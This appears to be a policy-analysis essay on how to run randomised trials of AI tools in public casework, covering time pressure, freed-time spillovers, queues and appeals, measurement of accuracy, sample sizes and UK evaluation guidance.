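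An office can measure how much harm a time limit itself does by adding a second group of officers. The first group uses the tool at its own pace. The second uses the same tool but must finish each claim within the time the first group spent on it. Both groups have the same time, so only the limit differs. If the first group gets 82% right and the second gets 79%, the limit lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points.

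If the clock lowers the figure equally for officers without the tool, Office A will measure 71% for them at 40 minutes, compared with 74% without a clock. Comparing that 71% with the 82% for officers who have the tool and no clock would credit the suggestions with 11 points. A yoked design makes this mistake if the officers with the tool work at their own pace and the others do not. Comparing the two groups that have clocks gives the correct 8 points (79 − 71). This comparison does not fully correct the error if the clock does more harm to officers without the tool, who probably have more left to read when time runs out.

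How much the objection matters depends on what the office wants to know. If a manager plans to require 60 claims a week, the pressure is part of what the manager needs to measure, so the trial should use the actual quota and not an on-screen countdown that officers would never see in normal work. If officers will choose their own pace, a countdown would measure their work under pressure they will not face, and a mild nudge or a yoked design with the extra clock group is better.

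Officers may also move work outside the limit. When the Home Office told officers to finish asylum interviews in two hours, further interviews became much more common. An officer given 40 minutes might send the claimant another question or put the file aside and return to it the next day. The log would then show 40 minutes for a claim that took 70, so the office has to include the time from every later session on the file.

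## What happens to the freed time

Staff can use the time a tool saves on one claim to work on other claims or shorten the queue, so the tool can change outcomes even for people whose claims were handled without it. A trial that compares claims handled with and without the tool can therefore be misleading, because the tool can affect both groups.

### The tool on half of an officer's claims

Suppose Office A gives an officer the tool on 20 of the week's 40 claims, picked by lottery, and still expects exactly 40 decisions. The 20 claims with the tool take 40 minutes each instead of 60, which saves 400 minutes. The officer spends the saved time on the other 20 claims, which now get 80 minutes each. In Office A, an extra 20 minutes on a claim raises accuracy by 6 points, and if this also holds above 60 minutes, the claims without the tool reach 86%.

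| | Minutes per claim | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with the tool | 40 | 82% |
| Same officer's claims without the tool | 80 | 86% |
| Claims of an officer who never has the tool | 60 | 80% |

The trial would show that the tool lowers accuracy by 4 points. But if the office used it for every claim and officers decided 60 a week, accuracy would rise by 2 points, from 80% to 82%. The manager would reject a useful tool because it had raised the control group's accuracy.

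Interference can also make a tool look better than it is. If new software slows an officer down by 10 minutes a claim, the control claims get only 50 minutes each and their accuracy falls to 77%, so the trial overstates the tool's effect on accuracy by 3 points. In Office B, where accuracy is the same at 40 and 60 minutes, the officer's extra time on the control claims would probably change nothing, and the trial would correctly measure a gain of 2 points.

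The Wisconsin bail trial also gave one judge a mix of cases with and without a tool. Wang and Baiocchi note that an earlier analysis of that trial found no evidence that one case affected the next, though the researchers conceded that their test might have been too weak to detect such an effect.

### Keeping the saved minutes in one group

The simplest remedy is to randomise officers instead of claims. An officer with the tool uses it on every claim, so any minutes saved go to claims in the same group. Randomising by officer and week, as Magesh and colleagues did in Colorado, also works if officers spend the saved minutes within the week. If they use time saved on Friday to start on Monday's files, some of the benefit may carry over into a week without the tool.

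Randomising officers rather than claims requires a much larger trial, because some officers are more accurate than others and chance may put the better ones in one group. The usual formula multiplies the required number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)s, where m is the number of claims per officer and s is the share of the variation in accuracy that lies between officers. Detecting Office A's 2-point gain took about 6,000 claims per group when the office randomised claims. If each officer decides 500 claims and s is 0.02, the office needs about 11 times as many claims, or about 130 officers in each group. It can reduce this number by recording each officer's accuracy before the trial and measuring the change.

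Even a lottery among officers fails if they take claims from a shared queue. Wang and Baiocchi assume that an officer's decisions may depend on that officer's own experience of the tool but not on whether colleagues have it. In a shared queue, however, officers with the tool could take the easy claims and leave the hard ones to their colleagues. The agency would then have to assign the tool by lottery to whole offices with separate queues. Few agencies have enough offices for a precise estimate, but they can introduce the tool in different offices at different, randomly chosen dates and compare each office with itself before and after, as well as with the others.

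The office can also measure the interference by giving different officers the tool on different shares of their claims. In Office A, with 40 claims a week for everyone, the results would be:

| Share of claims with the tool | Minutes on each other claim | Right, with tool | Right, without tool | Apparent effect of the tool | Right, all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | – | 80% | – | 80% |
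| 10% | 62 | 82% | 80.7% | +1.3 | 80.8% |
| 25% | 67 | 82% | 82% | 0 | 82% |
| 50% | 80 | 82% | 86% | −4 | 84% |

The apparent effect gets worse as the share rises, although the officer's overall accuracy improves. The 6-point difference between the bottom and top rows for claims without the tool isolates the effect of freed time, because neither set was handled with the tool. Without the row for officers who never have the tool, the office could detect a spillover but would have to extrapolate to estimate its size.

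### Sixty claims or forty

The tool's effect depends on the rule for using the time it saves, so randomising officers does not settle what the trial should measure. An office can measure how much the rule matters by giving the tool to two groups of officers, each with a different rule. Under fixed hours, officers work 40 hours and decide as many claims as they can at the faster pace. Under a fixed caseload, they decide the same 40 claims as before and spend the saved time on those claims.

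| Office A, one officer's week | Claims | Minutes per claim | Right | Right decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 40 | 60 | 80% | 32 | 8 |
| Tool, fixed hours | 60 | 40 | 82% | 49.2 | 10.8 |
| Tool, fixed caseload | 40 | 60 | 88% | 35.2 | 4.8 |

The tool therefore raises accuracy by 2 points under one rule and by 8 under the other. Fixed hours lead to 14 more right decisions a week than a fixed caseload, but also 6 more wrong ones.

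A manager can also set an intermediate quota. If accuracy rises steadily with time, as assumed above, an officer who decides n claims in 40 hours makes 0.3n − 7.2 wrong decisions. Each claim added to the quota therefore adds 0.7 right decisions and 0.3 wrong ones, although average accuracy never falls below 82%. The added claim is as likely to be decided correctly as any other, but it leaves less time for the others, which makes them less accurate. A manager who wants no more than the original 8 wrong decisions a week can raise the quota to 50 claims, but not to 60.

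In Office B, by contrast, where extra time does not help, a fixed caseload would produce 7.2 wrong decisions a week, and officers would have hours to spare. The manager should use those hours to work through the queue.

A trial's result thus holds only for the workload officers had during it. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024) make the same point about health programmes in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*. One such programme, Keheala, asks tuberculosis patients in Kenya to confirm daily that they have taken their medicine, and a support worker contacts those who do not. If the researchers enrol more patients without hiring more support workers, patients wait longer for a call and the programme helps each of them less. Beyond a certain trial size, enrolling more patients this way can even make the trial less likely to detect the programme's benefit.

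Boutilier and colleagues also describe a trial that found no effect from a programme to help heart-attack survivors take their medicine. A later analysis showed that patients who received help quickly were more likely to start taking it again, so the trial may have tested an understaffed version of a useful programme. Boutilier and colleagues advise researchers to report, alongside the results, how quickly people received the service.

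The British interview-summary pilot similarly depended on scarce staff, because specialists who can screen summaries of a few hundred cases could not keep up with tens of thousands.

### What workers do with the time

The best direct evidence on the freed-time route comes from a private company. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers at Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, to a treatment or control group. The workers handled about 680,000 chats in August 2024. For the 302 treated workers, an AI system answered customers with standard problems while the worker supervised and could take over. The treated workers handled all other chats themselves, as the control group did.

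Only about 6% of chats were standard enough for the AI to handle. But the other chats also became 1.8% shorter, and customers rated them 0.091 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers usually handle about three chats at once, and those with the AI switched away from difficult chats less often and for less time. Wang and colleagues conclude that workers moved their attention to the customers who needed a person.

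Weighting the results by the number of chats gives a rough estimate of the spillover. The AI shortened the chats it handled by 16.8%, but it handled so few that this cut the average chat by only about 1%. The other chats were 1.8% shorter, which cut the average by about 1.7%. More than half of the gain in speed therefore came from chats that the AI did not handle. The researchers could measure this only because they randomised workers.

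Quality improved less broadly. Customers rated chats eligible for the AI 0.412 points lower than similar chats in the control group, and the effect on ratings across all chats was not significant. Only 17% of chats received a rating. The share of customers who came back with the same problem did not clearly change in either kind of chat, so the better ratings may reflect more attentive service rather than better solutions.

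Alibaba's workers also had a financial incentive to use their time this way, which a public officer may lack. The company paid them per chat and multiplied that pay by a quality bonus. An officer on a salary with a weekly quota may gain nothing from spending an extra half hour on a difficult claim.

Tools can also create work that nobody did before. Liu and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, gave AI-drafted comments to teaching assistants on a machine-learning course, who could choose whether to write feedback to students. The assistants wrote feedback more often, but each piece took about as long as before, so they spent more time on feedback in total. The experiment involved only 11 assistants, but an office that introduces a tool for drafting questions to claimants should still check whether officers send more questions. This could improve decisions, but it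 would use up the time the tool was supposed to save and could lengthen the wait for replies.

Evidence on what public managers do with the saved time is much scarcer. The Home Office raised its asylum officers' targets in the month it finished introducing the policy search tool, but the timing does not prove that it did so to reclaim the time saved. If a ministry intends to raise quotas after introducing a tool, it should run the trial with the higher quota. Otherwise it will measure accuracy only under the old workload.

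### A queue of 2,400 claims

Suppose Office A has ten officers, 400 new claims a week and 2,400 claims waiting. Without the tool, the officers decide 400 claims a week, so the queue never shrinks and a new claimant waits six weeks. With the tool, working the same hours, they decide 600 a week. The queue falls by 200 a week and disappears after 12 weeks.

| | Claims decided a week | Wrong decisions a week | Wait for a new claimant |
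|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 400 | 80 | 6 weeks |
| With the tool, week 1 | 600 | 108 | 4 weeks |
| With the tool, week 7 | 600 | 108 | 2 weeks |
| With the tool, after week 12 | 400 | 72 | Almost none |

During those 12 weeks, the office makes 336 more wrong decisions than it would have without the tool. But it also decides 2,400 more claims, and it would eventually have decided a fifth of those wrongly without the tool.

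In return, claimants wait less. The queue averages 1,200 claims over the 12 weeks instead of 2,400, which saves 14,400 weeks of waiting in total, or about 43 weeks for each extra wrong decision. An office can judge whether the shorter waits justify the extra errors only if it knows how much a week of waiting harms people.

A trial inside this office would not detect the shorter wait. Suppose five of the ten officers get the tool, and each claim goes to the next free officer. Together they decide 500 claims a week, so after 12 weeks the queue has halved and a new claimant waits 2.4 weeks. But the wait is the same whichever officer decides the claim. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the tool has no effect on waiting, although it has already shortened the wait by more than three weeks. To measure that reduction, the agency has to compare offices with separate queues.

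### What a longer wait does to disability applicants

Waiting itself can change people's lives, but comparing claimants who had long and short waits is a poor way to find out how, because complicated cases take longer and the people in them may differ in health, work history or persistence. Researchers have therefore looked for delays that arise by chance.

Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015), in *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, studied just over a million Americans whose claims for disability insurance received a first decision in 2005. Within each state office, claims were assigned to officers almost at random, after adjusting for a few factors such as the type of illness. Officers at the 90th percentile of average handling time took 1.9 months longer than those at the 10th, so an applicant's wait depended partly on which officer happened to get the claim.

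Among applicants whom the agency approved at the first decision, each extra month of waiting reduced employment in later years by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, or 4 to 5%, and annual earnings by $130 to $240. The effect on employment was still present six years after the application. Earning more than about $1,000 a month while waiting would have disqualified applicants, and most stayed out of work. Autor and colleagues think that applicants' skills declined while they waited, but applicants may also have become less willing to work, or employers may have distrusted a long gap in employment.

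The method assumes that slow officers affected applicants only by being slow. Slow and fast officers approved almost the same share of claims, which supports the assumption but does not prove it, because they could still have approved different people. If slow officers were more careful and approved sicker applicants, those applicants would work less later for reasons unrelated to waiting.

Benefits cannot start until five months after the disability began, so a delay within those five months does not keep anyone waiting for money. Such delays had no detectable effect on later employment. If slow officers had simply approved sicker people, the difference in employment should presumably have appeared among these early decisions too, which makes this explanation less likely.

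The study also separates the effect of receiving disability benefits from the effect of appealing a refusal. People who are refused have more reason to work, but they often appeal and stay out of work while waiting, so a plain comparison of approved and refused applicants mixes the two effects. Autor and colleagues separated them by using chance differences in officers' generosity and speed. Allowing for the wait, they found that an award reduced employment among borderline applicants by 48 percentage points three years later, compared with 27 points when they ignored it. By the sixth year the estimates were 25 and 17 points, and chance could explain the difference.

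### What a longer wait does to refugees

In the Swiss asylum system, officials tended to let applications from one country accumulate and then decide them together. Two similar people who applied a week apart could therefore wait very different lengths of time. In *When lives are put on hold* (2016), Hainmueller, Hangartner and Lawrence used this variation to study refugees who applied between 1994 and 2004. One extra year of waiting reduced their later employment rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, a drop of 16 to 23%. The effect was similar across sex, age and origin. The researchers take this to mean that waiting discourages people, rather than eroding their skills.

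Hvidtfeldt, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *An estimate of the effect of waiting time*, applied the same method to 14,528 refugees in Denmark and offered a simpler explanation. Asylum seekers there could not take a job until they had a residence permit, so a refugee who waited an extra year had one year less to find work by any given date, even if the waiting did no other harm.

They separated these effects by changing the date from which they counted. Among refugees who had applied at the same time, an extra year of waiting lowered employment by 3.2 points. Among refugees who had held a permit for the same length of time, it made a difference of +0.4 points, which is well within the range of chance. The two estimates are linked:

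−3.2 (total effect) = 0.4 (effect of living through the wait) − 3.6 (a year's progress lost)

On these figures, nearly all the damage came from the lost year. Hvidtfeldt and colleagues avoid a strong causal claim because applicants' circumstances may also have affected how long their cases took.

In Sweden, a surge in asylum applications more than doubled processing times within a few months in 2014, so people who applied slightly later waited much longer. Åslund, Engdahl and Rosenqvist (2022), in *Limbo or Leverage?*, found that each extra month of waiting cut earnings over the first four years after the application by 2.3%. They found no damage to health in records of prescriptions and hospital stays. Measured from the date of the decision, refugees who had waited longer did better. Sweden generally let asylum seekers work and offered some language training while they waited, so some may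 have begun to settle in early.

For an office considering a faster tool, the relevant wait starts at the date of application, because the tool brings forward the decision but not the application. If the effect is proportional to the wait, the Swiss and Danish estimates imply that deciding a month sooner would raise later employment by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This gain is small for each person but worthwhile across thousands, and it applies only to people who are eventually granted asylum.

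Governments can also make waiting less harmful without deciding any faster. In *The long-term impact of employment bans on the economic integration of refugees*, Marbach, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2018) used a German court ruling to study rules that bar asylum seekers from working for a certain period after they arrive. They found that the bans did lasting harm to refugees' economic integration. If such a ban causes much of the harm of waiting, a country can lift it and still give officers the time they need to get decisions right.

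### Courts that sped up

A reform in Senegal shows that an authority can shorten the wait without hurrying the person who decides. In civil and commercial cases, a judge first holds pre-trial hearings, in which the parties assemble their evidence. A decree gave judges four months to finish this stage and allowed them to reject cases early. The court in Dakar applied the decree to its six chambers on different dates between November 2013 and March 2014, so researchers could compare chambers that had changed with those that had not yet changed.

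Kondylis and Stein (2021), in *The Speed of Justice*, followed all 5,297 cases that entered the court between 2012 and 2015. The pre-trial stage shortened by 46 days, from an average of 157. Judges held fewer hearings and set more strict deadlines, which stopped the parties from drawing the case out. Most of the time saved was therefore time when the judge was not working on the case, like the weeks a benefit claim waits in a queue.

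Quality did not visibly decline. Judges did not send more cases back for lack of evidence, their justifications were similar in length and cited as many legal provisions, and the parties were no more likely to say they would appeal. These measures are indirect, though, and a long justification can support a wrong ruling. Judges also rejected many more cases early, and the length of a justification is weak evidence of whether those cases deserved a hearing.

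Kondylis and Stein also matched the cases to firms' monthly tax filings. For every 100 days a case spent in pre-trial, a firm's monthly revenue fell by 3.2 to 5.0% on average. At that rate, the 46 days saved would be worth about 1.5 to 2.3% of monthly revenue. Surveyed firms reported that a lawsuit took managers away from running the business and led to more debt and less investment. The revenue estimate covers only firms that filed complete monthly returns, and it assumes that the reform affected their revenue only through speed.

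In Italy, Pezone (2017) used a reorganisation of court districts to study the same question and found that a 10% increase in the average length of civil trials reduced firms' employment by 2.4 to 2.9%. AI did not cause the change in speed in either Senegal or Italy, so these results concern the value of a shorter wait, whatever causes it.

### When the queue moves to appeals

Speeding up first decisions may not shorten the wait for people who receive a wrong one. The agency approved about a third of 2005's American disability applicants at the first decision. Of those it refused, 64% continued, nearly all by appealing, and 70% of those who appealed won at the next stage. The first decision took just under four months on average, but the whole process took just over 28 months for applicants who appealed or applied again. Applicants could submit new evidence on appeal, and some had become sicker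 in the meantime, so a win does not always mean that the first officer was wrong.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much extra error would cancel out a gain in speed. Suppose a tool brings every first decision forward by one month but also leads officers to refuse more people who qualify, each of whom then waits about 24 months longer. If officers wrongly refuse more than about 4 in every 100 qualified applicants they would otherwise have approved, qualified applicants wait longer on average than before (24 × 0.042 = 1). This assumes that everyone wrongly refused appeals and wins. In fact, 36% of refused applicants gave up, and those among them who qualified never received the benefit.

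Britain's asylum appeals backlog doubled. Hasty mistakes may have contributed, but refusing more people in a year also leads to more appeals, even if every refusal is correct.

An appeals backlog can grow in the invented office even though the tool makes its decisions more accurate. Suppose 30% of wrong decisions are appealed and the appeals office can hear 24 appeals a week. Without the tool, the officers make 80 wrong decisions a week, which lead to 24 appeals. While they use the tool to clear their queue, they make 108 wrong decisions a week, which lead to about 32 appeals, so the appeals backlog grows by about 8 a week. After 12 weeks the officers' queue is gone, and about 100 appeals are waiting.

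Wrong decisions then fall to 72 a week, which lead to 21.6 appeals. This leaves the appeals office with so little spare capacity that it needs another 42 weeks to catch up. The manager could hire a temporary appeals officer before introducing the tool, or use the freed time of the officers who decide claims. With only 400 claims a week to decide, they could spend 55 minutes on each and still have about 8% of their hours free for busy weeks. Accuracy would rise to 86.5%, wrong decisions would fall to 54 a week, and the appeals backlog would clear in 13 weeks.

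## Measuring time and quality in a trial

An office may learn little even from a perfectly randomised trial if it measures time or accuracy badly. To separate speed effects from quality effects, it needs to know how long the officer spent on each part of a claim, what the tool displayed, what the officer did with it, and whether the decision was right.

### Minutes from a log

Many published figures for the time AI saves come from asking users. The British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, and reported that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Participants estimated the savings themselves, according to the notes to a UK government press release. The figure now appears in the *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), the government's manual for departments writing business cases. A UK parliamentary committee wrote to ask how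 officials had calculated the "curiously specific" number, and warned that it might not represent the time actually saved. In another trial, government developers with AI coding assistants reported saving 56 minutes a day. The official report conceded that their answers about different tasks might overlap and might have been too optimistic, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.

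Even careful users can't accurately report how much time a tool saved them, because they have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. In a trial, this guess is unnecessary because the office's software can log the minutes spent in both arms.

The log should also divide each claim's minutes by task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants decided whether court cases in which the defendant had not responded met a list of legal requirements. One group saw AI recommendations and citations and the other did not. The website recorded the time each person spent on each requirement. A benefits office would instead record separate times for reading the file, reading the tool's output, looking up rules and writing. If an officer still takes 40 minutes but reads the file for 15 of them instead of 25, the tool has changed how the officer spends the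 time, and the total alone would not show this.

A few very long cases can also distort the results. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on tools that help people report illegal content online, capped the most extreme 1% of times at each end and then analysed the logarithms of all the times. This stops one forgotten browser tab from dominating the average, but an office that relied on the logarithms alone could misjudge its throughput. Suppose nine claims in ten fall from 30 minutes to 20 with the tool, while the tenth rises from 330 to 420 because the officer has to correct a poor draft. On the logarithmic scale, the typical time falls by 29%. The plain average is 60 minutes both before and after, so the office decides no more claims than before. An office should report both figures.

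### Edits and hidden suggestions

An edit log shows how much of the tool's text reaches the final document. It can't show whether an officer who changes nothing has approved a good draft or trusted a bad one, so the office also has to judge the quality of unedited drafts.

The office can also run the tool on every claim and hide the output in the control arm, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. Suppose officers who can't see the recommendation rule in line with it in 75% of claims, and officers who can see it do so in 83%. Showing the recommendation then moved 8 rulings in 100 towards the tool's advice. Without the hidden recommendations, the office would know only the 83% and might credit the tool with all of it.

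### What counts as right

Reviewers who don't know which decisions involved AI can't favour or penalise those decisions because of it, but they still need a better standard than a general impression of quality. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an experiment in which consultants made a yes-or-no recommendation on a task beyond the AI's abilities. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less accurate than those without, although they finished faster and their work seemed better. Reviewers who judged the reports only by how convincing they were would therefore have preferred the less accurate group's work.

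Where a decision has a right answer, reviewers can agree on it before the trial and score every decision against it. The default-judgment experiment used such answers, which researchers call gold labels. Even random mistakes by reviewers make a tool's effect look smaller. If reviewers misjudge one decision in ten, true accuracies of 80% and 82% will be measured as 74.0% and 75.6%, and the gap will shrink from 2 points to 1.6.

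Outcomes after appeal are cheaper to collect but easy to misread. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* describes a hypothetical trial of a tool that flags suspicious grant applications. Two groups of officers each assess about 20,000 applications. Officers with the tool reject 10%, and those without it reject 5%. Refused applicants appeal at the same rate in both groups, and the same share of appeals succeed. The guidance concludes that the tool did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications, but these figures imply about twice as many successful appeals in the group with the tool.

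The figures point the other way. Suppose a fifth of refused applicants appeal and half of them win:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Refusals | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 400 |
| Refusals overturned | 100 | 200 |

If one group of staff refuses twice as many applicants as another, and the same share of refused applicants appeal successfully in both groups, the first group has twice as many overturned refusals. An office should therefore divide successful appeals by all applications. Officials warn that some wrongly refused applicants never appeal, and suggest that a third group of staff could check past decisions directly.

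### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues ran a trial of the Colorado tool that suggests follow-up topics and drafts questions. They logged time and edits and used blinded reviewers. Eight officers worked on past unemployment claims in which the worker had quit. The researchers drew 200 claims from 94,279 such cases, excluding any that the eight had originally handled, and randomly gave each claim to four officers, two with the tool and two without. Officers handled 10 claims a week, starting with or without the tool at random and then alternating weekly. The trial lasted at least five weeks and produced 788 sets of questions instead of 800 because one officer was promoted midway.

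Six reviewers from the agency's quality team and senior management then compared the sets of questions in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. For each pair, they chose the set that would be better to send to a real person. The researchers used rankings instead of scores because a set of questions can be good in many ways, and because they then did not have to define "good" themselves.

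Officers with the tool drafted 4 seconds faster on average (p = 0.8). That p-value implies a margin of error of very roughly half a minute, so the trial rules out large savings in drafting time but not small ones. Drafts that took under two minutes became somewhat more common (p = 0.1). On complex claims, officers put the time they had saved into editing.

The edit log confirms that officers worked on the drafts. They used the tool's text unchanged 22% of the time and discarded almost all of it 1% of the time. Reviewers preferred the edited versions to the tool's own, so the editing was worth doing. Correcting the tool's drafts took officers about as long as writing their own.

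When officers followed up on a claim, they asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it (p = 0.002). They followed up on 87% of claims in both arms, so the tool did not lead them to write to more people.

| Comparison | Pairs | Reviewers' preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer with tool against unaided officer | 750 | No clear difference | 0.37 |
| Officer with tool against tool alone | 202 | Officer with tool | Below 0.001 |
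| Tool alone against historical questions | 90 | Tool 54%, historical 31%, equal 14% | 0.1 |
| Unaided officer against historical questions | 105 | Officer 56%, historical 26% | 0.001 |

The historical questions are those the agency sent when it first handled the claim. Reviewers tended to prefer the tool's unedited output to these questions, but there were only 90 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance. They more clearly preferred the unaided officers' questions to the historical ones.

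All eight officers rated the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved time. An agency that relied on the survey and the comparison with past records would have had good reason to buy the tool, but comparison with the control arm showed no average gain.

Two officers said that the tool often helped them find new topics. They asked 1.1 more questions with it, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts. Their unassisted drafts were weaker than their colleagues', but the gap closed when they used the tool. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may make quality more consistent between officers. But they grouped officers by what the officers said after using the tool, and those it had helped most were the most likely to praise it. The group also had only two people, so the result is only a reason to run another trial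 with new staff.

The trial measured the quality of questions, not of eligibility decisions. Nobody sent the questions to claimants, so there were no replies or rulings. The researchers had hoped that better questions would lead to more accurate rulings and fewer rounds of letters, but the trial could not test either effect. They recommend that future trials count the rounds of letters, the days to a decision and the appeals.

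### Three explanations, and a fourth

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for a tool that seemed to beat past practice but did not help the officers who used it.

The participants may have been better than the average officer whose past work was used for comparison. The agency picked them by interest, availability and managers' choice, and they were relatively experienced. If so, the tool might still help weaker officers.

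Working conditions may also have been easier in the trial than in normal work. Participants had no backlog, and the trial software showed the relevant details of each claim on one screen. Both arms had that screen, so any benefit from it was counted as part of unaided performance. An agency that installed both the screen and the suggestions might improve on its current work even if the suggestions added nothing.

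Or the officers may have taken more care because they knew that researchers were watching, which is known as the Hawthorne effect.

The weekly alternation allows a fourth explanation. Officers may have remembered the tool's suggested topics in the weeks they worked without it. Those who started with the tool had seen its suggestions before they wrote anything unaided, and by the third week every officer had used it. Wang and Baiocchi warn that people's unaided work can change after they have used an algorithm. In Colorado this would have improved the control arm's questions and made the tool's measured benefit too small.

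All four would make the unaided officers look better than the historical record, so comparing the trial with past questions cannot distinguish them. Each calls for a different change to the trial. The agency could invite officers at random, give participants a realistic caseload, log work unobtrusively for longer, or keep some officers away from the tool throughout.

### Trials without a backlog

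The lack of a backlog matters most for separating the routes by which the tool affects decisions. Officers who have all the time they want can read everything with or without the tool, so it doesn't free up time they need for reading, and it is less likely to lead them to skip pages. Attention then differs little between the two arms, and the trial mainly measures what the suggestions add when officers aren't rushed.

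Suppose a backlog normally limits officers in the invented offices to 40 minutes per claim, with or without the tool, but a trial on past claims allows an hour.

| | Office A | Office C |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, no tool | 80% | 80% |
| Trial, tool | 88% | 82% |
| Gain in the trial | +8 | +2 |
| Backlog, no tool | 74% | 70% |
| Backlog, tool | 82% | 82% |
| Gain under the backlog | +8 | +12 |

Office A's trial measures the gain correctly, but claimants will get 82% accuracy, not the 88% measured in the trial. Office C's trial measures a gain of 2 points when the real gain is 12, because the tool mainly does work that only hurried officers skip.

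The results in Office C would also fall in the same order as those in Colorado. Its past records come from hurried weeks, when 70% of decisions were right. Unaided officers in the trial get 80% right. A tool that is right 75% of the time by itself would do better than the past decisions but worse than the unaided officers.

Magesh and colleagues conclude that their tool would probably improve quality in practice, especially when caseloads are high and many staff are new. That would happen in Office C, but in an office where officers need time to check the tool's advice, the backlog would shrink the benefit. The trial had no arm with a heavy caseload, so it can't show which of these offices Colorado resembles.

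A time limit does not reproduce the pressure of real casework if it is too generous. The default-judgment experiment limited participants to 10 minutes per case, although court staff typically take about four. The limit came from pilot averages because participants were inexperienced. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so the resulting errors favoured the party requesting the judgment. An office that wants to reproduce the pressure of its backlog should base the limit on its own logs of busy weeks and record unfinished work as unfinished.

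### How many decisions a trial needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracy rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

decisions. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For 80% against 82%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.1476 = 0.3076 and the squared difference is 0.0004, which gives about 6,000.

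| What the office wants to find out | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Is accuracy 82% rather than 80%? | 6,000 per arm |
| The same, if reviewers misjudge one decision in ten | 11,500 per arm |
| Is accuracy 74% rather than 80%? | 770 per arm |
| Does the tool's benefit differ by 2 points between two paces? | 12,500 in each of four cells |

The number of decisions a trial needs falls with the square of the difference to be detected, so a gap three times as large needs roughly a ninth (here, an eighth) as many. This favours trials that test the routes separately. In Office A, the 6-point loss from hurrying is much easier to detect than the 2-point total effect.

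These figures assume that decisions are independent. When some officers are more accurate than others, detecting the 2-point gain could take about 130 officers in each arm, unless the same officers work in both. No group in the British asylum pilots had more than 60 officers. Colorado's officers differed so much that a trial with separate groups would have been unworkable, so Magesh and colleagues had each officer work in both arms. Even if the trial's 788 drafts had been independent eligibility decisions, it could have reliably detected only gaps of about 8 points or more from a base of 80%.

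An office that wants to show that a tool does no harm needs an equivalence test. A p-value of 0.37 means that the data don't prove a difference, not that the two arms are equal. In an equivalence test, the researcher sets the largest gap that would not matter and checks whether the data rule out a larger one. The experiment on reporting illegal content used a margin of 5 points, with 150 people per group. If accuracy were about 80%, a trial of that size could never pass, because the margin of error alone would exceed 5 points. The trial would need about 1,100 decisions per arm to have an 80% chance of passing when the two arms really are equal.

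### What British guidance requires

Britain has unusually detailed official advice on these trials. HM Treasury publishes guidance on evaluating AI tools, dated July 2025, alongside *The Magenta Book*, its general handbook on evaluation. Officials revised the handbook in May 2026 and added advice on using AI to carry out evaluations, according to the Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026).

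The UK government's guidance tells evaluators to consider randomised trials first, and to plan them before staff get the tool. An office can randomise who gets the tool, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it. Evaluators should record outcomes before the rollout and document exactly what "business as usual" involves. By that standard, Colorado's control arm, which had a single screen and no backlog, did not closely match business as usual.

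The advice is less demanding about measuring time and quality. In one of its invented examples, civil servants record their own times and take an average of 3 hours 15 minutes to write a briefing note with a language model, against 4 hours 55 minutes without it. Supervisors and an independent expert score a random sample of the notes, but only the expert doesn't know which ones involved AI. The scores are 80% with the tool and 81% without, and officials conclude that the tool saved time without reducing quality. They did not decide in advance how large a drop in quality would matter.

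The example also includes a more useful check, in which evaluators look for false statements in the tool's output and then for the same statements in the finished notes. This shows which of the tool's mistakes staff adopted.

For questions about how a tool works, officials recommend testing several kinds of evidence against a written account of the expected causes. None of the four worked examples varies how long staff have. A department that copied the briefing-note trial would learn the tool's total effects on time and quality, the two averages that Offices A and B share. To learn more, it would need a trial arm with guaranteed time. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* similarly advises British police forces to capture both reduced time and reduced error, and calls a randomised trial the most robust method.

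Departments writing a business case use the benefits manual, which has separate formulas for staff time, waiting and mistakes. For mistakes, the UK government recommends

benefit = (average number of incorrect decisions before − average number after) × average cost of reprocessing each one

Office A's officers make 8 wrong decisions a week without the tool and 10.8 with it, so the formula gives a loss even though the error rate falls. This makes sense for the appeals office, which has to deal with the extra wrong decisions. Officials acknowledge that automation may increase incorrect decisions. They also warn against counting a benefit twice, which is easy to do here. If the 20 minutes saved on each claim are used to decide more claims, the office can count either the value of the officers' time or the value of the shorter queue, but not both.

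All of these formulas compare averages before and after the tool is introduced. If Colorado had used them with its historical questions as the baseline, it would have credited the tool with an improvement that unaided officers also achieved.

### Old models, reusable designs

The UK government also asks evaluators to specify which model they tested and how staff used it, because the estimates may change as the technology does. Colorado's tool ran on Llama-3 8B, a small open model from 2024, which the agency could keep on its own secure system. Much stronger models now exist, and they might write drafts that need less editing, so the 4 seconds could become a real saving. Officers might also stop checking drafts that are usually good and miss the occasional bad one.

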